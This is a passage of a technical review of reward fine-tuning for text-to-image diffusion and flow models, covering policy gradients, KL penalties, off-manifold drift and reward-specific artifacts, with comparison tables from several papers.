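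The guidance scale complicates the comparison. At a scale of 2.0, FlowDPO raised the original model's HPSv3 from only 5.38 to 7.18 and its text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93, but GenEval fell from 0.53 to 0.49. Some of FlowDPO's poor performance at 4.5 may therefore come from combining a strongly tuned model with strong guidance. The methods' reported checkpoints also used different amounts of compute, from 252 to 711 GPU-hours.

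A smaller test on FLUX.2 reproduced the main contrast. FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.83 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.07 to 7.88, while ThermoDPO raised both, to 0.72 and 9.54. This test did not include training on winners alone, the strongest simple alternative.

None of these image experiments measures distance from the natural-image manifold. Han and colleagues infer drift from lower scores and visible damage, but a lower GenEval score can also mean that a natural-looking picture shows the wrong objects. They expect drift to be easiest to notice with rewards such as OCR, which score only the text, and harder to notice with PickScore, which judges the whole picture. However, a reward that judges the whole picture can still miss damage, as HPS did when it performed near chance in Hong and colleagues' artifact test.

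The human evaluation covered 30 prompts, and one of the paper's authors judged every pair alone. This judge generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality and found its text accuracy competitive.

All the preference training here was offline, with pairs fixed in advance, so the loss could push the model toward images that neither the text reader nor a person had scored. Han and colleagues leave online training, which scores new samples as the model changes, to future work. Online training could reveal a damaged image only if the reward model gave it a lower score.

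## What policy-gradient fine-tuning does to the images

Policy-gradient training works online, scoring fresh samples from the current model in every round. It needs only the scores, not their gradients, so it can use many useful rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of a JPEG file, the number of wrong letters on a sign, or the number of giraffes that an object detector finds.

Some researchers also consider policy gradients safer than backpropagating the reward. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL raised ImageReward quickly but led the model to produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. According to Hong and colleagues, that paper's hypothesis is that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. A stronger version of the argument is that policy gradients cannot leave the pretrained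 manifold because they only reweight images the model already makes.

### Denoising as a series of random decisions

Take a sampler that adds fresh noise after each denoising step. From the noisy image z it computes a mean m(z), and then it draws the next image,

z′ = m(z) + s·e,

where e is standard Gaussian noise and s sets its strength. Only m depends on the network's weights. The log-probability of the step is −‖z′ − m(z)‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, which is easy to compute, whereas the probability of a finished image is not.

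DDPO, the algorithm that Black introduced, treats each step as a decision in a game that pays out the reward at the end. The derivative of a path's probability p is p·∇log p, and the log-probability of a path is the sum over its steps. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

E[r(x)·Σ ∇log p(z′|z)],

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. For a Gaussian step, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean is e/s. So the update moves each step's mean toward the noise that the sampler happened to draw, in proportion to the final reward.

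In practice, developers first subtract the average reward, so that below-average images push the mean away from their noise. Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, draws 24 images for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. With four images, rewards of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do rewards of 0.900, 0.902, 0.902 and 0.904. Once a prompt's images are about equally good, training therefore responds just as strongly to differences that may only be errors in the reward model.

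### Reweighting has no edge

The safety argument holds for a single update, which uses only images that the current model generated. But a Gaussian step gives every possible next image some density, so repeated reweighting can move the model's outputs anywhere in image space.

In the earlier example, the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane. Suppose the last step has mean height 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the reward rises with height, and each round of training raises the mean by 0.01. After 100 rounds the mean is at height 1, ten standard deviations above where it started. The original model would reach that height with a probability below one in 10²³. Yet every image used in training was an ordinary sample from the model at the time. DDPO limits how much each round can change the probability of a step, but small changes still add up over many rounds.

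Damage from one round of fine-tuning can also cause more damage in the next. When Black fine-tuned only the prompted prediction with a simpler training method, performance fell rapidly after the first round. The suggested explanation is that the strength of classifier-free guidance no longer suited the updated model, so its samples got worse and the next round trained on them. Training on the guided prediction solved the problem.

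That simpler method, reward-weighted regression, reweights most literally. It trains on the model's own samples with the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-scoring images more weight. DDPO beat it on all three rewards in the comparison, and resampling more often did not close the gap.

The reweighting argument is right in one respect, because a policy gradient cannot reinforce something that never appears in the samples. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 never successfully generated "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black notes that training on this prompt alone would probably never have helped. The model improved on it by learning from other prompts. An exploit that works on only one picture and never appears by chance should be equally hard to find, but an exploit that transfers between prompts can spread as bike riding did.

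### A smoothed reward gradient

Policy gradients do not use the reward's gradient, but they follow a smoothed version of it. For a single Gaussian step that ends in the finished image, Stein's lemma states that

E[e·r(m + s·e)] = s·E[∇r(m + s·e)].

The lemma follows from one integration by parts, because the Gaussian density φ(e) has gradient −e·φ(e). The policy gradient with respect to m is E[r·e/s], which by the lemma equals E[∇r(m + s·e)], the reward's gradient averaged over a Gaussian centered at m. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same identity for language models, with the random changes applied to the weights.

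Smoothing removes some exploits and leaves others untouched. If the reward has a ripple whose wavelength equals s, averaging shrinks it to about three billionths of its height, so a pattern that raises the score only when every value is exactly right has almost no effect on training. But averaging leaves a steady slope unchanged, whether it runs along the manifold or straight off it. If the reward keeps rising as colors become more saturated or edges sharper, the policy gradient will push the images in that direction.

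For an earlier step, r stands for the average reward of the images that the remaining steps would produce. If those steps add no noise, the chain rule means that the gradient of r includes their Jacobian, the same factor that removes the normal component when guidance uses a flow map. Early in sampling, policy gradients are therefore filtered automatically, at least until training has changed the sampler. The last step's gradient is not filtered because no steps follow it.

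### Random drift from the updates

All this holds for the average update, but a real update uses a limited number of samples. Suppose the reward rises steadily in one direction of a latent code with 16,384 values. After normalization, one image contributes a useful push of average length 1 and a random push of typical length 128. Averaging over 24 images reduces the random push to 26 and leaves the useful one at 1. Most of that random push points off the manifold. Since the weights are shared across many prompts and steps, much of the random part cancels in practice, but not all of it.

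McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, consider the randomness in policy-gradient updates a serious weakness. They argue that it lets image features the reward ignores, such as style, drift freely, and that this drift gradually damages the images. In their experiments, Flow-GRPO began to introduce artifacts after long enough training. Policy gradients are less safe in this respect than direct reward gradients, which do not have to estimate a direction from random noise.

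Their alternative generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random changes along the way, and trains every step to move toward the image with the higher reward. Both images come from the model and lie close together, so the difference between them should run mostly along the manifold. The method converged faster than Flow-GRPO, reached higher rewards and produced fewer artifacts.

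### The first experiments: file size, beauty and descriptions

The rewards in DDPO (2023) still illustrate the range of outcomes well. Two of them were based on file size and used prompts naming 398 kinds of animal. Rewarding smaller files led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth the remaining animal. Rewarding larger files led it to add sharp edges and high-frequency noise, and eventually to produce only noise.

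Fine-tuning on the aesthetic score turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. The images that people had rated highest in the scorer's training data were mostly artwork, so the scorer favored artwork and fine-tuning moved the model toward it. These drawings are plausible pictures, and they are a failure only if the user wanted a photograph.

The fourth reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description of the image. The prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. Fine-tuning made the images match the prompts much better, but it also made nearly all of them more cartoon-like or artistic, a style that no part of the reward specified. Black offers two explanations, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. Pictures of chess-playing animals in the pretraining data are probably mostly cartoons, in which case the style came from the prior. Or LLaVA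 may recognize simple cartoons more easily, in which case the model was exploiting the reward.

The clearest exploit is still the written numbers on counting prompts, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a related problem in much newer systems, where some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested. It adds a separate check for such text to the reward.

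DDPO did not penalize the model for moving away from the original. The researchers inspected each run by hand and took the paper's pictures from the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. In a side experiment with ImageReward as the reward, the held-out aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. Training also affected images of animals and household objects that had not appeared in any training prompt, so a change of style is unlikely to be limited to the prompts that caused it.

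### Flow-GRPO with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues extended policy-gradient fine-tuning to flow-matching models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward, with and without a KL penalty on the model's velocity. One reward is the score from GenEval's object detector, so an image with three giraffes instead of the requested four gets 0.75. The first column gives the score that each run optimized, and the other columns give measurements of images generated from a separate set of general prompts.

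| Training | Optimized score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 (from 0.63) | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy, no penalty | 0.93 (from 0.59) | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
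| Text accuracy, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 (from 21.72) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval made the images much worse by every measure. The drop in DeQA, from 4.07 to 2.77, is the most informative because DeQA rates distortion, damaged texture and similar low-level flaws, which are typical signs of off-manifold drift. With the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score of 0.95 and DeQA hardly changed. The damage was therefore not necessary for achieving that score. It looks more like the drift that McAllister and colleagues describe, in directions that don't affect the object detector's output.

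The gain in GenEval also seems largely genuine. The penalized model improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on kinds of objects absent from training. After training on two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score for spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

With PickScore as the reward, all five quality scores rose even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the overlap between PickScore and the other metrics. But the images lost variety, and different starting noises gave nearly the same picture in a single style.

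Studies disagree on how much the penalty helps. Liu and colleagues found that its benefit went beyond that of stopping training early, though it required longer training and some prompts still led to reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found similar hacking at equal reward. It also reports that preference rewards lead to recurring styles, colors and layouts, and that rewards based on factual checks do more harm. With the latter, backgrounds become simple or disappear, and structures that raise the reward repeat across the image, sometimes very early in training.

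Newer methods learn faster but still have this problem. Several of them add noise to the images they generate and train on the noisy copies instead of the sampler's path. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports that image quality collapsed severely when two such methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, were trained on text accuracy. Its own method avoided the collapse and matched Flow-GRPO's best text reward in about a forty-eighth of the steps, though Flow-GRPO kept better image quality at a substantially lower reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the reference model as one cause. These methods compare the model with a copy that is updated during training, and if the copy follows the model too closely, the two can drift away together.

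### The biases of particular rewards

Hong and colleagues studied how the choice of reward affects the damage. They trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a vision-language model used to judge whether the image matches the prompt; and the sum of the HPS and Grounding DINO rewards. They tracked a range of other scores during training.

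Each run mainly improved the kind of score it was trained on. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but made object counts and prompt match worse, and the 1-billion-parameter run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM improved both scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

The images showed biases that matched the rewards. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, and adding the detector did not fix this because HPS still dominated training. The detector and ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to detect but the images less varied and less realistic.

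The same biases appear in diffusion and flow models, although Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model. The plain scenes resemble the missing backgrounds in *Explicit Critic Guidance*. *NormGuard* (2026), a paper on flow models, lists over-sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting as known effects of optimizing PickScore or HPS.

Bent, doubled and merged objects appeared with every reward, and the artifact test helps explain why. On its 202 pairs, the detector gave both images the same score 143 times, and ORM did so 149 times. When the detector's scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 46 of 59 cases. The detector therefore tied the two images far more often than it ranked the flawed one higher. If all the images in a group get the same score, normalized rewards don't train the model to avoid the artifact.

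### Rewarding the absence of artifacts

Hong and colleagues then built the missing reward, ArtifactReward, from a vision-language model that they did not retrain. They ask the model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. To find a good question, they started with a simple one, had a language model examine the images it got wrong and propose better wordings, and kept the best. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The process needed only about 200 labeled images.

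They added this reward to each of the others and trained again. The table gives realism scores from GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

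ArtifactReward improved realism in every pairing. Adding it to HPS lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.61 to 0.55 on the smaller model, presumably because the colors became less extreme. Perceived quality on another benchmark also fell slightly when the larger model trained on HPS, the detector and ArtifactReward together.

Without ArtifactReward, every ordinary reward raised realism on the smaller model, but HPS and the detector lowered it on the larger one. Han and colleagues acknowledge that moving beyond the pretrained manifold can help a weak model, and the smaller Janus-Pro may be such a case. If a model's images look unrealistic before fine-tuning, there is little reason to keep its later images close to them.

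These results make a good case for including realism in the reward, but they don't show that ArtifactReward would remain reliable under prolonged optimization. It is another learned score, it chose the wrong image in 39 of the 202 pairs, and the main judge of the results was also a vision-language model.

### Noise added for exploration

Flow-matching models have a further source of drift. A plain flow sampler makes no random choices, so a policy gradient has nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise during training. Let n be the share of noise in the image, so that n = 1 − t, and let one step reduce it from n to n′. Flow-GRPO adds noise of variance

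a²·(n/(1 − n))·(n − n′),

with a = 0.7, and shifts the mean along the score to compensate. With infinitely many small steps, the images at every noise level would follow the same distribution as before. Training, however, uses only ten steps.

With 40 steps, images from the noisy sampler looked the same as those from the plain one. With ten or five, colors drifted and fine detail blurred. Liu and colleagues found that training on these images still worked, because it only compares images within a group, and that it was faster. When they raised the noise level *a* far enough, image quality collapsed, the reward fell to zero and training failed.

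Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, trace part of the problem to the formula. The right amount of noise falls continuously during a step, but Flow-GRPO uses the value from the start of the step throughout. Their method, SAGE-GRPO, integrates over the step instead, which gives the variance

a²·[log((1 − n′)/(1 − n)) − (n − n′)].

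The effect is easy to calculate if the data consist of a single image, because then any excess noise is off the manifold. The table assumes ten equal steps, a = 0.7 in both methods, and the correct amount of noise before each step.

| Step | Correct noise afterwards | Flow-GRPO | SAGE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| From 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| From 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

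The correction removes close to half of the excess in the first of these steps, about a third in the last, and little in between. After each step, the image is noisier than the network expects. McAllister and colleagues also criticize this mismatch, and their sampler avoids it by denoising slightly past the intended level and then adding just enough noise to return to it.

The formula also weights the steps unevenly. The gradient for each step is proportional to e/s, and with Flow-GRPO's noise it is nine times as large at n = 0.1 as at n = 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on the late steps, where fine detail forms and the denoiser corrects least. SAGE-GRPO rescales the gradients so that all steps count about equally. It also adds two KL penalties, one toward the model from the previous update and one toward a copy of the model that it refreshes periodically.

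Zheng and colleagues tested the method on HunyuanVideo 1.5, a video generator, with a reward model that scores visual quality, motion and prompt match. They weighted the three scores equally in one setting and gave prompt match double weight in the other. The table gives the unweighted sum of the three scores after training. CPS is another way of adding exploration noise.

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on the prompt |
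|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| CPS, no penalty | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| SAGE-GRPO, no penalty | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| SAGE-GRPO, both penalties | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The full method was best by a wide margin in the second setting but did worse than Flow-GRPO without a penalty in the first. With the corrected noise and rescaled gradients but no penalties, the method beat Flow-GRPO in the first setting and fell below the original model in the second. The evidence for the noise correction alone is therefore mixed.

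The human evidence is stronger. In the second setting, 29 people compared videos for 32 prompts and preferred SAGE-GRPO to Flow-GRPO in 84 percent of comparisons for visual quality and 79 percent for motion. They were judging the whole method, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The scores in the table come from the training reward, and the two held-out scores, CLIPScore and PickScore, barely changed.

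### Drift or exploitation

The observations fall into the two kinds of failure as follows. Some of them fit neither cleanly.

| Reward | Change in the images | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Large JPEG files | Noise replaces all content | Off-manifold drift |
| Small JPEG files | Backgrounds vanish, surfaces turn smooth | Exploitation at first, drift in long runs |
| Aesthetic score | Photographs become drawings | On-manifold exploitation, if the user wanted a photograph |
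| LLaVA's description, activities | Cartoon style | On-manifold, cause uncertain |
| LLaVA's description, counting | Writing in place of the right number of animals | On-manifold exploitation |
| GenEval or text accuracy, no penalty | Distortion and damaged texture | Mostly off-manifold drift |
| PickScore, no penalty | Nearly the same picture for every starting noise | Loss of variety |
| HPS | Oversaturated colors | Exploitation when mild, drift when extreme |
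| Object detector or ORM | Plain scenes with central objects | On-manifold exploitation |
| All four rewards on Janus-Pro | Doubled limbs, merged bodies, bent objects | Drift away from real images |
| Too much exploration noise | Color drift and blur in training samples | Off-manifold drift |

Doubled limbs are the most awkward case because no photograph shows a person with three arms, but image generators sometimes draw such people even without reward training. A policy gradient can make these images more common just by reweighting what the model already produces, and the results still look broken.

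A KL penalty offers little protection against artifacts that the original model already produces fairly often. If 5 percent of the original model's images have a doubled limb, fine-tuning can raise that share to 50 percent with a KL divergence of as little as 0.83 nats. For an artifact that the original model produces once in a million images, reaching 50 percent requires at least 6.2 nats.

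## Tying the fine-tuned model to the original

Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so developers often add a training penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the original. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, under which the ideal result is the reward-tilted distribution. Computing this divergence for finished images would require their probabilities, which are hard to compute, so developers use an upper bound they can calculate one denoising step at a time.

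### The penalty, step by step

Suppose both models sample by z′ = m(z) + s·e, with the same noise strength s. Starting from the same noisy image z, the tuned model draws z′ from a Gaussian centered on m(z), and the original would draw it from an equally wide Gaussian centered on m₀(z). The log-ratio of the two densities is

(‖z′ − m₀‖² − ‖z′ − m‖²)/(2s²).

Substituting z′ = m + s·e and averaging over e leaves the KL divergence for this step:

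‖m(z) − m₀(z)‖²/(2s²).

The probability of a whole path is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the logarithms add. The KL divergence between the two models' paths is therefore the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the noisy images that the tuned model visits. Ignoring the intermediate images cannot increase a KL divergence, so this sum is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images.

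Since m depends linearly on the network's output, each term is a weighted squared difference between two noise predictions or two velocities. With the noise that Flow-GRPO adds during training, a step of length h at noise share n contributes about

1.58·h·((1 − n)/n)·‖v − v₀‖²,

where v and v₀ are the tuned and original velocities. The same change in velocity therefore costs 81 times as much at n = 0.1 as at n = 0.9. This is a useful property, because the denoiser corrects least in the late steps.

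Some implementations drop the weight. Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), the method of Zhu and colleagues, weights all noise levels equally, so it penalizes late changes less than the weighted formula would. In a plain flow sampler, s is zero and the formula no longer applies, so the squared velocity difference is only a substitute for the divergence.

### What a small total still allows

A sum of squared differences does not depend on where in the image the changes occur. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 latent values, and 64 of them cover a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, enough for a hand in a full-length portrait. Changing each of those 64 values by 1, roughly one standard deviation, gives a squared difference of 64 and could ruin the hand. Changing all 16,384 values by 1/16 gives the same total but might be hard to notice.

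Averaging over prompts hides damage in the same way. If a tuned model ruins the images for one prompt in 100, with a penalty of 100 nats on that prompt, and leaves the other 99 unchanged, its average penalty is only 1 nat.

The penalty also applies to changes in the sampling process that leave the distribution of finished images the same, as Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. For example, if the data form a round Gaussian cloud, a flow that also rotates the cloud produces exactly the same distribution, but its velocities differ from the original's at almost every point, so the penalty can be large.

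The right penalty strength is hard to predict. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues added the penalty to DRaFT and tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 50 in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion XL gave high-quality images at a strength of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

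A KL penalty evidently does not guarantee that the images stay sensible, and the choice of optimizer also matters. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three KL-penalized methods for raising an aesthetic score with a limited number of queries to it. SEIKO, which backpropagates through a learned stand-in for the score, reached 7.80, but its ImageReward was −1.69, so its pictures no longer matched their prompts. A policy gradient method reached 6.63 with an ImageReward of −1.35. The paper's own method, SQDF, takes one denoising step, estimates the finished image from the result, and differentiates the reward through that single step. It reached 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14.

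### Penalizing only some of the images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that a penalty on every image is wasteful, because only images with a misleading reward need one. To find these images, they compare each image with the rest of its batch and calculate

u = w − (w₁ + w₂)/2.

Here w is the share of the batch that the image outscores on the trained reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares it outscores on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95 percent of the batch on text accuracy, but 30 percent on the aesthetic score and 40 percent on ImageReward, has u = 0.60. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10 percent of images with the highest u.

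The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or a set number of steps has passed. To favor variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from its nearest neighbor in the group.

The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. The run with an ordinary penalty also left out the division by the group's standard deviation.

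| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalized run and did much less damage. It uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to choose which images to penalize, so those scores are not independent evidence. HPSv3, which is independent, fell below the original model's level with GARDO. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 higher but at a lower GenEval score, so the table does not show which method does less harm at equal reward.

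GARDO probably misses broken structure, because neither of these scores detected it reliably in the artifact test by Hong and colleagues. If a duplicated arm lowers neither score, u stays low and GARDO applies no penalty.

Replacing the reference also weakens the limit on total drift, because small moves add up. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of half a nat, but ten such moves in the same direction, each measured from a new reference, give a divergence of 50 nats from the original.

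CRD keeps a fixed reference and multiplies the penalty by the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image with a reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the penalty of an image with a reward of 1. Zhu and colleagues intend this to speed up early learning and to restrain the model later, when high rewards are more likely to come from exploits. The rule needs no extra reward models, but it gives a correct image and an exploit the same penalty if both earn the full reward.

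CRD uses the original model with classifier-free guidance as its reference, but samples the fine-tuned model without guidance. The original is much weaker without guidance, so tying the fine-tuned model to the unguided original could lower image quality.

After training on text accuracy, CRD reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept ImageReward at the original model's 0.87. DiffusionNFT reached 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81. Flow-GRPO with its ordinary penalty matched CRD's text accuracy and had a slightly higher ImageReward, so CRD's advantage over Flow-GRPO is mainly speed. In a separate comparison, scaling the penalty by the reward sped up training with little loss of quality, judging by reward curves and sample images.

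### Penalizing a change in the distribution

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty but add a second term that depends on the finished images. Their framework, DFR, turns a distance between two distributions into a bonus for each image. In the simplest version, the bonus is

b(x) = E[d(x, x′)] − E[d(x, y)],

where x′ comes from the tuned model, y comes from the original, and d is a power of the distance between latent codes. The first term favors images unlike the tuned model's other outputs, and the second favors images close to the original's.

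Suppose the original model's images lie at −1 and 1 on a line, half at each, and the tuned model produces only images at 1. If d is the ordinary distance, an image at 1 gets a bonus of 0 − 1 = −1, and an image at −1 gets 2 − 1 = 1. Training therefore favors an image at −1 if the tuned model happens to produce one. When the two distributions agree, the bonus is zero everywhere.

One other version uses the Fréchet distance between image features, and another uses DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. The DreamSim version rewards only variety and does not pull the model toward the original. All three versions build on *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*. The table compares them with that method's best velocity penalty, after each had reached a score of 0.96 on the trained reward. FID measures distance from the original model's images. The figures are averages over three runs.

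| Method | FID, GenEval | Diversity, GenEval | FID, text | Diversity, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Velocity penalty alone | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR, latent distance | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR, Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

On GenEval, the DreamSim version had 29 percent more diversity than the velocity penalty alone, with no more drift. It still had about a quarter less diversity than the original model. A stronger velocity penalty could not have produced the same result, because every strength above the one in the table failed to reach 0.96 in all three runs. This comparison at equal reward is better evidence than one after equal training time would be. The bonuses added only 3 to 9 percent to the time per step.

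The latent distance is much less sensitive to small artifacts than to a loss of variety. Two independent latent codes with 16,384 values of unit variance are about 181.0 apart. Changing 64 of the values by 1, as in the example of the hand, typically increases that distance by 0.1 percent, to 181.2.

### Training on images alongside the reward

Other methods tie the tuned model to a collection of images. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, attribute reward hacking to unreliable penalties in existing methods. Their method, DDRL, reverses the usual KL divergence by penalizing KL(data‖tuned model), which is averaged over the data instead of the tuned model's own samples. In practice, DDRL adds a denoising loss on real images or on images from the original model.

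The direction of the divergence affects which changes are heavily penalized. The table gives the penalty in nats, assuming the data have the same distribution as the original model's images.

| Change | KL(tuned‖original) | KL(data‖tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| An artifact rises from one in a million images to half | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| A composition falls from half of the images to one in 10,000 | 0.69 | 3.9 |

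DDRL's penalty should therefore preserve variety better but prevent rare artifacts less well. It also avoids a practical problem with the usual penalty, which compares the two networks on noisy images that the tuned model produces. If those images become unlike anything the original was trained on, the original's predictions for them are a poor guide. DDRL's penalty instead uses a denoising loss on real images.

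The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that DDRL's experiments used more than a million GPU-hours and 10,000 human evaluations. In one experiment, a video model trained directly from its pretrained state reached about the same reward as one that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its denoising loss was also as low (0.119 against 0.121), so it had not drifted further from the data. However, DDRL optimizes this loss during training, so a low value is only weak evidence that the videos look natural.

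### Mixing the two models during sampling

A developer can also reduce drift after training. Clark and colleagues multiplied the LoRA adapter by a number below one, and Jena and colleagues show what this corresponds to. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ* the tuned ones, and suppose the training loss near θ* is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H. Adding the penalty α·(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) moves the minimum to

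θ₀ + (θ* − θ₀)/(1 + α).

Halving the adapter is thus equivalent to training with α = 1, as long as the bowl shape holds all the way back to the original weights. Halving also shrinks good and bad changes alike.

Jena and colleagues argue that reward hacking is inevitable without some restraint. The average reward is highest only if every sample has the highest possible reward, so if one image per prompt scores highest, the optimal model always generates that image. This also explains why Clark and colleagues could not restore variety by randomly disabling parts of the reward model, because the average over the random versions is itself a fixed reward.

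The argument holds for a model that can represent any distribution and is trained to the optimum. It proves only that the model loses variety, since training on a perfect reward would also lead to a single image, and that image would be excellent. Whether the image has artifacts depends on the reward.

Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), blends the two models' noise predictions at each sampling step:

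γ·ε₀ + (1 − γ)·ε_θ,

where ε₀ is the original's prediction and ε_θ the tuned model's. The weight γ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. The original model therefore sets the composition, which keeps the pictures varied, and the tuned model then moves each one toward a nearby version with a higher reward.

Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, with PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. AIG balanced reward and diversity better than a KL penalty or a scaled adapter, though its lead was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants, people preferred AIG to unrestrained DRaFT for variety and image quality. AIG did little to improve how well images matched their prompts. Jena and colleagues explain that AIG relies on there being a high-reward image close to the one the original model has begun. Such an image plausibly exists when the style has to change,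 but is less likely to exist when the number of objects does.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, switch abruptly from the original model to the tuned one during sampling. With a model trained by ordinary ReFL, the switch had to come early, because the tuned model needed most of the 40 steps to produce attractive pictures. So they trained a model specifically for the late steps. In training, it denoises real photographs with noise added and learns to raise the reward of the results. A denoising loss and occasional ordinary ReFL steps limit overfitting.

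The table shows Stable Diffusion XL trained on HPSv2.1. Here FID measures distance from real photographs. The last two rows use the original model for the first 20 and 35 steps respectively.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| ReFL after a switch | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
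| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

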